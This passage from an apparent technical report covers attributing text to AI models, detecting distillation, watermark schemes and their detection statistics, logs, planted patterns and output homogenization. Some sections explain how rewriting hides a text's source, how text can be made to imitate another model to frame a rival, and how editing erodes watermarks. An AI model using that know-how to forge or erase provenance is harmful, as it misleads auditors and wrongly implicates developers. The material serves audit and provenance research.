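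A model is much harder to identify when it has edited human writing than when it has rewritten its own. In *OpenTuringBench*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) trained attribution methods on news articles by seven open models and tested them on edited articles. The best method scored an F1 of 0.87 when a model had rewritten its own article, but no method scored above 0.29 when a model had revised a human's article, or above 0.15 when it had continued one. Ko and colleagues later reached 98.8% accuracy on the self-rewritten articles with ATLAS, but only 41.9% on the articles that mixed human and machine writing. They leave working out who wrote which part of a text to future research.

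The same contrast appears when the question is only whether a machine was involved. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, took 1,800 human texts and had four open models produce matching versions. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts.

| Text | Caught by Fast-DetectGPT | Caught by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Written by a model, then rewritten by the same model | 78.3% | 83.0% |
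| Written by a human, then rewritten by a model | 30.8% | 15.1% |

The two kinds of rewritten text are not equally easy to detect, as they would be if rewriting simply replaced the old fingerprint with the rewriter's. The origin of the content therefore still matters after a model has reworded it. The amount of rewording may matter too, since a model may add less of its own wording when it rewrites a human's text than when it writes from scratch.

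Some rewriters are also easier to identify than others. When Modarres and colleagues asked their eight models to rewrite a supplied passage, the classifier recognized Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30 of 40 cases and GPT-4.1 in only five. Cleaning data with a model might therefore leave anything from an obvious trace to almost none, depending on the model.

These findings suggest that a developer who has Claude tidy up Claude's own reasoning, as Anthropic accused Zhipu of doing, probably leaves most of Claude's fingerprint in place. If a different model rephrases Claude's answers, an auditor with an ordinary classifier may well identify the rephrasing model, which chose the words, and miss Claude, which supplied the answers. Light editing of human text may leave the auditor without a confident answer.

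Tripto and colleagues argue that who counts as the author of a paraphrased text depends on why one is asking. They would credit the original author when ideas matter most, as in a plagiarism case, and the paraphraser when style or word probabilities matter most. The original model matters more to an auditor investigating distillation, because the developer wanted its answers and reasoning. Someone checking a licence might care about both the original model and the paraphraser.

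It may be possible to trace a document's ideas and its prose separately. The study *Frontier models need only one text* had models judge whether a human or a machine was responsible for each. On documents with human ideas and machine prose, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 99.3% of the time and about the prose 81.2% of the time. On fully machine-written documents, it was right about the prose 96.5% of the time. Some of the missed cases may be trivial, because the benchmarks counted even very light edits as machine prose, and one set of edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Because the judges only chose between human and machine, nobody yet knows how well they could name one model for the ideas and another for the prose.

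### Making a text look like another model's

Hiding a text's source and imitating another model are different aims, and this affects what an auditor can conclude. If someone rewrites a GPT text to pass for Gemini's and a classifier attributes it to Grok, the rewriting has hidden the source but failed to imitate Gemini.

*Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often imitation succeeds, using summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT models. Classifiers identified the correct one of the four for 85.9% of the unmodified summaries. After the summaries were rewritten to imitate a different model chosen in advance, the classifiers attributed 60.8% of them to that model.

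For comparison, the classifiers got 14.1% of unmodified summaries wrong. If those mistakes were spread evenly, the classifiers would attribute about 4.7% of each model's summaries to each of the other models. A "Claude" verdict would then be about 18 times as likely for a text Claude wrote as for one GPT wrote, which is fairly strong evidence that Claude wrote it.

The possibility of imitation weakens the attribution considerably. If someone had rewritten a tenth of the GPT texts to look like Claude's, with the same success rate, the classifier would attribute about 10.3% of GPT's texts to Claude, and that verdict would be only about eight times as likely for a Claude text as for a GPT text. If someone had rewritten all of them, it would be 1.4 times as likely, and the auditor would learn almost nothing from it. The classifier's accuracy on unmodified text would be 85.9% however many texts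 had been rewritten, so the auditor couldn't use it to detect the imitation.

A match can therefore point to the wrong model. A dishonest seller could pass off a cheap model's answers as Claude's, or someone could plant text in a dataset so that its owner appears to have broken a rival's terms of use. Collecting more texts makes the wrong attribution more likely. If the classifier attributes each rewritten text to the imitated model 60.8% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote over 101 texts would pick that model about 99% of the time.

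A guilty company can also claim that someone else imitated its model's style, and the auditor can't refute this from style alone. No published case shows that anyone has imitated a model to mislead an audit. The test covers only summaries and four candidates, so the success rate could be higher or lower elsewhere.

### What an auditor can do

An auditor should measure a classifier's error rates on text processed in the same way as the disputed text. If paraphrasing makes the classifier mistake more of model B's texts for model A's, an auditor who corrects the count using error rates from unparaphrased text will attribute part of the dataset to A even if B wrote all of it.

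The auditor can reduce this problem by training the classifier on processed copies of the candidates' answers as well as the originals, using the kinds of processing the developer is likely to have applied. If the developer's processing scripts are available, the auditor can run them. Otherwise the auditor has to guess which processing was used, and should try several rewriters. Sun and colleagues used the same rewriter in training and testing, so their results don't show that a classifier trained on one model's paraphrases works on another's.

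The auditor should also include models likely to have rewritten the text in the candidate pool. If a classifier attributes the text to a model that developers often use to clean data, the auditor can report that this model wrote or rewrote it, then look for an earlier source using a classifier trained on that model's paraphrases.

Combining several kinds of feature helps somewhat when the text has been paraphrased. In tests by Modarres and colleagues, using all four kinds together beat word features alone by 3.7 points after full paraphrase, and by 1.9 points after paraphrase and stripping. When the text had only been trimmed and stripped, word features alone did slightly better, at 67.8% against 67.0%. Subtracting the candidates' average embedding raised accuracy on the most altered text to 59.4%, but an auditor would first have to alter the candidates' answers in the same way.

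The auditor should report the error rates on altered and unaltered text side by side, and state which alterations the tests covered. The most useful figure for an accused company is how often the method attributed edited text from other models to that company's model. If the method's answer changes from one plausible alteration to the next, the auditor should abstain.

Even a carefully measured error rate covers only the alterations the auditor thought to test. Serious accusations therefore need evidence from outside the text. If the auditor can inspect the internals of both models, one option is the method in *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether one model's weights derive from another's.

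The auditor gives both models 60 pairs of prompts that differ by a single word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". Inside each model, attention weights set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The method records how these weights change between the two prompts in each pair, then compares the two models' patterns of change across all the pairs. Related models had similarity scores above 0.98, and unrelated ones scored below 0.22. The score was still 0.986 for a version of Llama 2 7B trained on another 700 billion tokens, but a model made by combining three others scored only about 0.79 against two of them.

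Because the method doesn't use the model's prose, paraphrasing the model's outputs can't affect the result. But like SeedPrints, it needs access that commercial developers rarely give, and it can't show who wrote a text. If a developer trained a student model on a rival's answers but started from separate weights, the auditor would do better to look for records of how the developer obtained the answers, such as the rival's account logs. A watermark might also help, although, like a fingerprint, it can be removed or forged.

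## Watermarks, usage logs and other records of origin

Stylometry relies on habits that a model acquired by accident. A provider can also create evidence of origin deliberately, by hiding a signal in its model's text or keeping a record of what the model wrote. This evidence can be much stronger than a stylistic match, but it covers only text generated after the provider began doing this, and often only the provider can check it.

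### How a green-list watermark works

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the green-list scheme for watermarking text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, a function uses the provider's secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, for example a quarter green and three quarters red. The split looks random, but the same key and preceding tokens always produce the same split.

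The software then adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the logit of every green token and lets the model draw a token as usual. If the green tokens had a combined probability of $q$ before, they now have

$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{\delta}}{q\,e^{\delta} + 1 - q}$$

With $q = 0.25$ and $\delta = 1$, the probability of a green token rises from 25% to about 48%. Where the model gives a red token a 99% probability, the probability of a green one rises only from 1% to 2.7%, so the watermark rarely introduces a wrong word but also leaves little trace there.

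To check a text, someone with the key repeats the split for every token and counts the green ones. They don't need the model or the prompt. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and the text has $T$ tokens, a writer who doesn't know the key should produce about $\gamma T$ green tokens by chance. The z-score shows how far the actual count $g$ is above that:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

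Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and a 200-token text contains 90 green tokens. Chance would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.12, so $z = (90 - 50)/6.12 = 6.5$. Someone without the key would produce 90 or more green tokens less than once in a billion texts. A 50-token passage with the same share of green tokens has a z-score of only 3.3, because the z-score grows with the square root of the length.

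The calculation treats the tokens as independent. A repeated phrase gets the same split each time, so the detector should count it only once.

Editing weakens a watermark more than the number of changed words suggests, because each token's list depends on the tokens before it. Suppose the list depends only on the previous token, and an editor replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens at random. A token still counts as evidence only if both it and the previous token survive, which happens 56% of the time. The expected z-score falls from 6.5 to 3.7. If the list depends on the previous four tokens, the expected z-score falls to about 1.55, below the 2.33 threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

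### Which providers mark their text

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, with a transition period for older systems. Three large providers have introduced text watermarks or begun introducing them.

Anthropic has gone furthest with text watermarks. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that support them, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The marks apply worldwide, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Text from six of the older models may lack a reliable mark if the customer changes sampling settings such as temperature. Regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some other groups can apply to use the detector, which is still in private preview.

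According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It uses a key and a few preceding words, instead of a random number, to choose between plausible words, and doesn't favour a green list. A model that follows "The results were" with "mixed" 12% of the time still does so on average, but the key determines in which texts. A detector checks whether a text's word choices match the ones the key would have produced.

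Google uses SynthID watermarking in Gemini, according to the think tank CEPA. In the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* on Google's developer forum, a poster said that this includes text from the Gemini API, Google AI Studio and Antigravity. The poster had first said that it didn't cover API text, but corrected the answer after checking with the team.

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced its own text watermark, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) calls textGrain. API customers could opt in immediately, and OpenAI planned to start marking ChatGPT and Codex text for EU users within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, text watermarking is an early technology with significant limitations, and researchers get access to the detector first.

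Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere have also signed the EU's code of practice on marking, according to the list that the European Commission (2026) last updated on 18 November. Signing is a commitment and doesn't show that a company's models already mark their text. The list doesn't include xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. A watermark in the sampling software would also be of little use for models with public weights, because anyone who runs the weights can use software without it.

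A distillation audit depends mainly on whether the teacher's provider marks its text, so it matters little that the accused companies are not on the list. Timing is a bigger problem, because in August 2026 Anthropic described its watermark as a feature of future Claude models. The exchanges it accuses other companies of collecting between March and July should therefore carry no mark.

### What a detected watermark proves

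A detected watermark is evidence that a model chose many of the words. Anthropic says its detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original, while light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's word choices to detect. The watermark is also weaker in factual passages and program code, because they leave the model less choice. If a developer had Claude rewrite answers by GPT, a watermark would point to Claude rather than GPT, as a style classifier often does.

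Each detector works only with its own key, so an auditor with a text of unknown origin would have to ask every provider. If ten providers each ran a detector with a 1% false positive rate, and the errors were independent, there would be a 9.6% chance that at least one detector flagged a text that none of their models wrote.

A watermark detector's false positive rate is essential information. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the company's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. In August, The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had published no false positive or false negative rates.

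A detector that catches only 17% of edited text is a poor test of a single passage, but it could still be useful for a dataset. It would flag about 170 of 1,000 edited passages by the marked model, against about 10 of 1,000 passages by people. The auditor can estimate the model's share of the dataset with the same correction as for a classifier, but the estimate depends heavily on how much the text was edited. Suppose the detector flags 5% of a dataset's passages. If nobody has edited them, the marked model wrote about $(0.05 - 0.01)/(0.80 - 0.01)$, or 5%. If someone has changed a quarter of the words, it wrote about $(0.05 - 0.01)/(0.17 - 0.01)$, or 25%.

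### How a watermark passes to a student

A model trained on watermarked text can inherit the watermark, a property that researchers call radioactivity. In the green-list scheme, the teacher's text contains more green tokens than ordinary text. Training on it makes the student more likely to produce those tokens in similar contexts, even without access to the watermark key.

The idea of tracing training data through watermarks comes from computer vision. According to *Watermark Basins*, Sablayrolles and colleagues showed in 2020 that invisible marks in images leave a statistical trace in a model trained on them, detectable even when only 1% of the images are marked. Sander and colleagues extended the idea to language models in 2024.

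An auditor who can only query the student collects its answers and counts the green tokens. If the student's weights are public, the auditor can use a more sensitive test, feeding the student watermarked text and recording its most likely next token at each position. The auditor then counts how many of these predictions are green, leaving out any that the student could have copied from earlier in the text.

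Because the auditor can collect so many predictions, the second test can detect a very small preference for green tokens. With 100,000 independent predictions, a green share of 26% instead of 25% gives a z-score of 7.3. But this sensitivity can also produce false positives. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that watermarking selects for passages where the likely next word is green. A model that uses language much as the text's author does will therefore predict green tokens more than a quarter of the time, even if it never trained on the text. The auditor needs to compare the student with similar models that certainly didn't train on the teacher's text, not just with chance.

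*TextSeal* (2026) reports distillation experiments that trained student models on worked solutions carrying one of three watermarks. All three watermarks passed to the students, which scored 10–15% higher on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, than before training. Training on watermarked solutions improved scores about as much as training on unmarked ones, so a developer would not have seen a drop in quality that suggested its data was watermarked.

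#### The mixture-of-experts experiment

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, tested whether a watermark could survive both the theft of a model's weights and distillation from the stolen model. A thief can switch off a watermark that exists only in the sampling software, so they trained theirs into the weights. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The watermark made three secretly chosen experts in each model favour a fixed green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary.

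To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model to find the positions where the text passed through one of the three experts. The detector counts the green tokens that come next, and compares the count $H$ with what the unmarked version of the model would have produced:

$$Z = \frac{H - \sum_t \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mu_t(1-\mu_t)}}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the total probability that the unmarked model assigns to green tokens at position $t$. If $\mu_t$ is 0.9, a green token at that position adds very little evidence of a watermark.

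The team calibrated the detector on four kinds of innocent text: text by the unmarked model, by people, by another model family, and by an innocently fine-tuned version of the same model. It then used the strictest of the four thresholds. For one model, when the team calibrated only on the unmarked model's text, the detector flagged 4.7% of human text instead of the intended 1%. With the strictest threshold, the detector caught an average of 92.5% of 300-token watermarked texts across eight models, but only about half of 100-token ones.

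For the distillation test, two marked models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, continued 40,000 text openings, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B on the results. These students contained no experts that could carry the mark, so they could only have learned it from the text. The detector flagged 79.2% of texts by OLMoE's students and 81.1% of texts by DeepSeek's, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for control students that had learned from the unmarked models.

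These rates are for single texts. If the texts are independent, a few would be enough to tell such students apart. Out of ten texts, the detector would flag at least five 99% of the time for a student of the marked OLMoE, and less than once in a million times for a control student. But independence is doubtful because the green list is fixed. A model that never trained on the marked text but happens to favour several words on the list would keep getting flagged, and ten texts would then be little better than one. The researchers recommend including control students when setting the threshold, since the control rates were slightly above 1%. In a real case, the student's developer might also mix the teacher's text with other data, which would probably weaken the signal.

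Te Lintelo and colleagues' comparison of methods lists ordinary sampling watermarks as not surviving distillation, which seems to contradict *TextSeal*. This is probably because they assume the thief has the weights and runs the model without the watermark, so its text is unmarked. However, a company that distils a model through its provider's API gets marked text.

Further training and paraphrasing both weaken the watermark. When te Lintelo and colleagues trained the marked models on ordinary web text, the share of output the detector caught fell from more than nine-tenths to roughly two-thirds. When another model paraphrased the output, the detector caught about a third of one marked model's texts and a little over half of the other's. As with a fingerprint, not finding a watermark is weak evidence that a model didn't learn from the teacher.

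A mark can also pass to a student model that never sees the teacher's prose. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes planting one through scores alone, as when a developer trains one model on another's grades. The student picked up a mark in the form of its answers and in how it solved problems. The mark was still detectable after continued training, and targeted removal weakened it further. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to grade answers for this kind of training.

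### Request logs and stored answers

A provider's request log records which account sent which prompt and when, and sometimes the model's answer. Of these records, only the log can identify who sent the prompt. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing about the user, so a watermark might establish that text in a disputed dataset came from Claude, but the logs would be needed to show who collected it. Logs were the main basis for the public accusations of distillation in 2026.

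As in those cases, logs may point to a reseller and don't show what happened to the answers. The accuser also normally keeps the logs, so outsiders have to trust that nobody has altered them. A provider could reduce this problem by publishing a short cryptographic digest of each day's log. An outside expert with access to the log could then check it against the digest, which would no longer match if anyone had edited an entry since.

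If the provider also stores the answers, it can search them for matches to a disputed text. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) notes that the Google DeepMind paper on SynthID-Text treats such "retrieval-based" detection as separate from watermarking. The provider can compare the wording, or it can use embeddings to compare the meaning, which should find some paraphrases that no longer carry a detectable watermark.

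If a disputed text exactly matches a long answer in the provider's logs, it almost certainly came from that answer, or both came from the same earlier text. For example, if the model gave each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 80%, the chance of it writing the same answer again would be $0.8^{200}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. A match is weaker evidence if the model always picks the most likely token, because it can then give any number of customers the same answer to the same prompt. The provider also has to check that the user didn't paste in the text that the answer repeats, and that the disputed text didn't exist before the logged answer.

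Looser matches are much weaker evidence because the database is so large. If two unrelated texts have a one-in-a-billion chance of being similar enough to count as a match, a search through ten billion stored answers would return about ten false matches for every text that the provider's models did not write. The provider therefore needs a stricter threshold as the database grows.

Storing every answer is expensive and raises privacy concerns. Customers may ask a provider to delete their conversations, and deleted answers can't be matched to training data. Outsiders can't search the logs unless the provider lets them, and they can't easily verify a provider's claim that it found no match.

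### Patterns planted on purpose

A provider can also plant a recognizable behaviour in its model and look for it later in a suspect model. The simplest version is a secret question with a fixed, unlikely answer. Liu and colleagues note that researchers call this technique both fingerprinting and watermarking. The planted behaviour isn't a fingerprint as this report uses the term, because the provider adds it deliberately.

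A secret question is useful for detecting a copied model but less useful for detecting distillation. A student model would have to train on the question and its answer to learn the pairing, and a company collecting answers to ordinary prompts would probably never send that question.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, planted sentence structures that appear in answers to ordinary questions. Their method, PROSE, starts with a private set of templates for how a conclusion relates its parts, such as a calculation and its result, or clinical evidence and a diagnosis. A teacher model writes answers that follow the templates, and a program discards those that don't match closely enough. The owner then fine-tunes its model on the rest, mixed with ordinary instruction data. Because the templates describe relations between ideas, a sentence can keep its structure when its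 words change.

To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new questions and counts the answers whose conclusions follow a template. The team estimated that an unmarked model would do so by accident at most 2.95% of the time. For a false positive rate of at most one in a thousand, the threshold is

$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\frac{100}{2}\ln 1000} \approx 21.5$$

which the team rounded up to 22. The method identifies a model as the owner's only if more than 22 of the 100 answers match.

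PROSE detected the planted pattern in all 57 combinations of marked models and test conditions, and in none of the unmarked models. A student model passed the detection threshold even when only 5% of its distillation data came from the subject area with the pattern. The tests covered small Qwen and Llama models answering maths and medical questions, so the false positive rate across the much wider range of public models is still uncertain.

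*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) puts the pattern in the teacher's written reasoning instead, and sets out four conditions for it. The test should nearly always detect a student trained on the marked reasoning, and almost never flag one trained on unmarked reasoning. The marking should also lower the teacher's and the student's accuracy only slightly, if at all. The conditions don't cover secrecy, but a provider would also need to keep the pattern secret, because someone who learned it could filter it out or plant it in another model to incriminate that model's developer.

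### Signed metadata

Files can carry a signed note about their origin. Anthropic and OpenAI use an open standard called C2PA, whose signed notes are called Content Credentials. The provider calculates a digest of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature is genuine and nobody has changed the signed content. According to OpenAI's help page on C2PA, the note can include which tool created a file, when, and other details of the file's history. Anthropic offers a free tool for checking files from Claude.

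No one can forge a valid signature without the private key, so a valid one is better evidence that a file passed through the provider's system than any statistical test. Like a watermark, it doesn't prove that the model was the original author. Converting, re-saving or screenshotting a file can easily remove the signature, which is one reason OpenAI also puts SynthID watermarks in its images.

Signed metadata is of little use for training text. Text copied from a chat window has no file to hold the metadata, and developers who collect web pages or documents for training usually keep only the words. A signature might help with a whole dataset, if its makers signed the file and every later developer kept the original.

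### Dataset documentation

The most direct record of origin is data lineage, which documents where the training data came from and what was done to it. For each example, the developer could store the prompt, the name and version of the source model, the date, the licence, and every later rewriting or filtering step. If one model wrote an answer and another rephrased it, this record could show both, which stylistic methods can't do reliably.

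An auditor might suspect the same developer that keeps the record. Public documents are much less detailed than the record above. For example, the training summaries linked from OpenAI's *EU AI Act* page describe in general terms the content used to train its models. A developer's admission that it used a particular teacher is strong evidence, because it has little reason to invent one. Omitting a teacher is much weaker evidence that the developer didn't use it, since the developer may be hiding a source or may not know that a dataset it bought contains another model's text. A regulator with access to the original files can test the record, for instance by searching for watermarks or comparing a sample with the stored answers of the named provider.

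### Comparing the methods

A stylistic fingerprint needs no preparation, so an auditor can look for one in text written before anyone added watermarks, and in text by models whose developers would never cooperate. But it has no secret key, so anyone who studies a model's style can try to imitate it.

| Method | Who must act beforehand | Who can check | What a match shows | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
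| Fingerprint | Nobody | Anyone with samples from the candidate models | The text or student resembles one candidate more than the others | Imitation, rewriting, related models, a source missing from the pool |
| Text watermark | The provider, before its model writes the text | The provider, and anyone it gives access to the detector | The marked model chose many of the words | Short or edited text, models without a mark, false positives |
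| Inherited watermark | The teacher's provider, before distillation | Anyone with the key and enough of the student's output or predictions | The student probably trained on marked text | Later training, mixed data, poor control models |
| Request logs | The provider, when the requests arrive | The provider, or a court or regulator that obtains the logs | An account requested particular answers | Proxies, resellers, deleted logs, no evidence of training |
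| Stored-answer search | The provider, when the model answers | The provider, or someone it allows to search | The text is the same as, or close to, an answer the model gave | Deleted answers, loose matches, text that the user supplied |
| Planted pattern | The provider, before releasing the model or its answers | Anyone who knows the secret pattern and can query the suspect model | The suspect probably derives from or learned from the marked model | Discovery of the pattern, filtering, too little marked data |
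| Signed metadata | The provider, when it creates the file | Anyone with the public key | The file passed through the provider's system | Copying, conversion, screenshots; plain text has no metadata |
| Dataset documentation | The student's developer, while assembling the data | Anyone who can read it, but only someone with the data can verify it | The developer declared a source | Omissions, errors, unlabelled text from the web |

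## Measuring whether models are growing alike

The measurements that trace a text or a student model to its source can also show whether different models' answers are becoming more similar. Researchers call this homogenization, a term that also covers one model's answers becoming more repetitive. If unrelated models are becoming more alike, an auditor needs a stronger match before connecting any two of them.

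### Three quantities that can move separately

Variety within a model is how much its answers to one prompt differ. Distance between models is how far apart their typical answers are. Separability is how often the best possible classifier could identify the right model from a single answer.

Take one feature, such as sentence length, and suppose that its values follow a bell curve for each of two models. The curves have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and their averages are a distance $d$ apart. If either model is equally likely to have written a text, the best rule is to draw a line halfway between the averages and name the model on whose side the text falls. Its accuracy is

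$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With a gap of 2 and a spread of 1, accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or about 84%. Now suppose the gap halves to 1 while each model's spread falls to 0.4. The models have moved closer together, but accuracy rises to $\Phi(1.25)$, or about 89%, because the narrower curves overlap less. Had the spread stayed at 1, accuracy would have dropped to 69%.

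Many researchers don't measure the gap directly. They average the distance between individual answers by different models, which mixes the gap with each model's own variety. For embeddings of length one, with distance defined as one minus the cosine, the average distance between answers by models A and B to the same prompt is exactly

$$D_{AB} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \frac{D_A + D_B}{2}$$

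where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the models' average embeddings, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the average distances between two answers by the same model. If both models become more repetitive, $D_{AB}$ falls even if the gap between their average answers stays the same. Researchers therefore need several answers per model and prompt to know whether the models are approaching each other.

### How similar the answers are

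The best-known evidence of sameness comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which put 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users to more than 70 models and analysed 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which has a maximum of 1.

In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers by different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some models also shared phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

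Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question share its topic. Using many of the original answers, they measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of pairs by the same model exceeded 0.8. Some of the effect therefore remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

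Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the claim that models' metaphors for time fall into two clusters, rivers and weavers. Of 750 such metaphors that they collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river, and the next most common image appeared in 18.4%. This pattern of one dominant image and many rarer ones is arguably more uniform than two clusters. But people have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how varied human answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that models had written most of the ones people sent in.

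Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking models for single words and counting exact matches. The study gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses.

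Parikh also compared the models with people, using existing records of what people name when asked for examples of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. Word frequency doesn't explain this, because if models had picked among the observed answers in proportion to how common each word is, the top answer would have taken 12% on average, but it took 63%. This is good evidence that models agree with each other more than people do, at least on questions of this kind. But one-word answers contain almost no style, so they can't show whether models write alike.

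### Similar ideas, different habits

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 answers to each of 279 open-ended prompts from 18 models and compared the answers' content and form on 25 measures. The table shows the average distance between two answers by the same model and between two by different models. The measures use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The last column covers 15 of the models, one per year from each of five open model families.

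| Measure | Same model | Different models | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | −10.0% |
| Information in individual sentences | 0.263 | 0.321 | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | −39.8% |
| How common the words are | 0.089 | 0.164 | +32.5% |
| Stock openings | 0.068 | 0.324 | +85.1% |
| Stock closings | 0.100 | 0.304 | +169.0% |

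By the formula for $D_{AB}$, more than half of the embedding distance between different models (0.101 of 0.176) is variation found within each model's own outputs. For stock openings, the distance between models is almost five times the distance within a single model.

Models can seem similar and still be easy to recognize because embeddings mostly capture subject matter and ideas, which models share, while a classifier or a judge can also use openings, closings and word choice. The strongest judges in *Frontier models need only one text* used these features to recognize nearly all texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though they mistook Kimi K3 for Claude.

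Embeddings also match human judgments of similarity only partly. Qiu and colleagues had annotators rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings and a statistically insignificant 0.140 with the form ratings. Comparing the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606.

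Qiu and colleagues also give each measure a normalized score:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{intra}}$ and $D_{\text{inter}}$ are the distances within and between models, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. A score of 1 means two models' answers are as similar to each other as answers from the same model are. The score is 0.905 for embeddings and 0.101 for stock closings.

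A low $N$ does not necessarily mean that the models differ much. With 18 models, 17 of every 18 random pairs come from different models. If a habit depends on the model and not on the prompt, random pairs are therefore about as far apart as answers by different models, and $N$ is close to zero even if the models differ only slightly. The raw distances are safer to compare.

### Whether the distances are shrinking

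*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released from March 2023 to July 2026. It used Jiang and colleagues' 100 prompts and a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of objects such as a shoe. It divided the release dates into nine periods and compared only models from different providers.

On the creativity test, the average embedding distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the open-ended prompts it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To keep providers with many models from dominating, the team drew one model per family in each period and fitted the trend. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the trend was downward every time. They collected only one answer per model and prompt, so they couldn't measure variety within models. The drop could mean that the models converged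 or that each became more repetitive.

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) also found that newer models were closer to models from other families than older models were. They compared 32 models on 10,000 prompts from public benchmarks, and the trend held with three other embedding models. Yet 21 of the 32 were closest to a model from their own family. Many benchmark questions have one right answer, so models probably look more alike partly because more of them get it right. GPT-2, by far the oldest and most distant model, also makes the downward trend in distance steeper.

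Qiu and colleagues had many answers per prompt, so they could measure variety within models separately from distance between models. Between 2024 and 2026, variety within models changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. Distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14. For how common the words are, the distance within models fell from 0.097 to 0.080, while the distance between models rose from 0.138 to 0.183. The distance between models was therefore about 1.4 times the distance within them in 2024 and 2.3 times in 2026, which should make models easier to tell apart by this feature. On embeddings, however, models from different families moved closer together, as Patel and colleagues also found. The five families studied were mostly small open models, which may not represent the leading commercial ones, and the models' sizes also changed over the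 period.

The one-word answers show no common trend either. Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are given everyone else's:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{c_a + 1}{n + V}$$

where $c_a$ is the number of times other models gave answer $a$, $n$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is the number of distinct answers. An extra bit means that a model's answers are half as likely to come from the other models. GPT models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen also became more conventional. Claude models fell from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest score of all, but Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Parikh found no trend across the whole group after allowing for the different tiers of model.

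### A dense style that many models share

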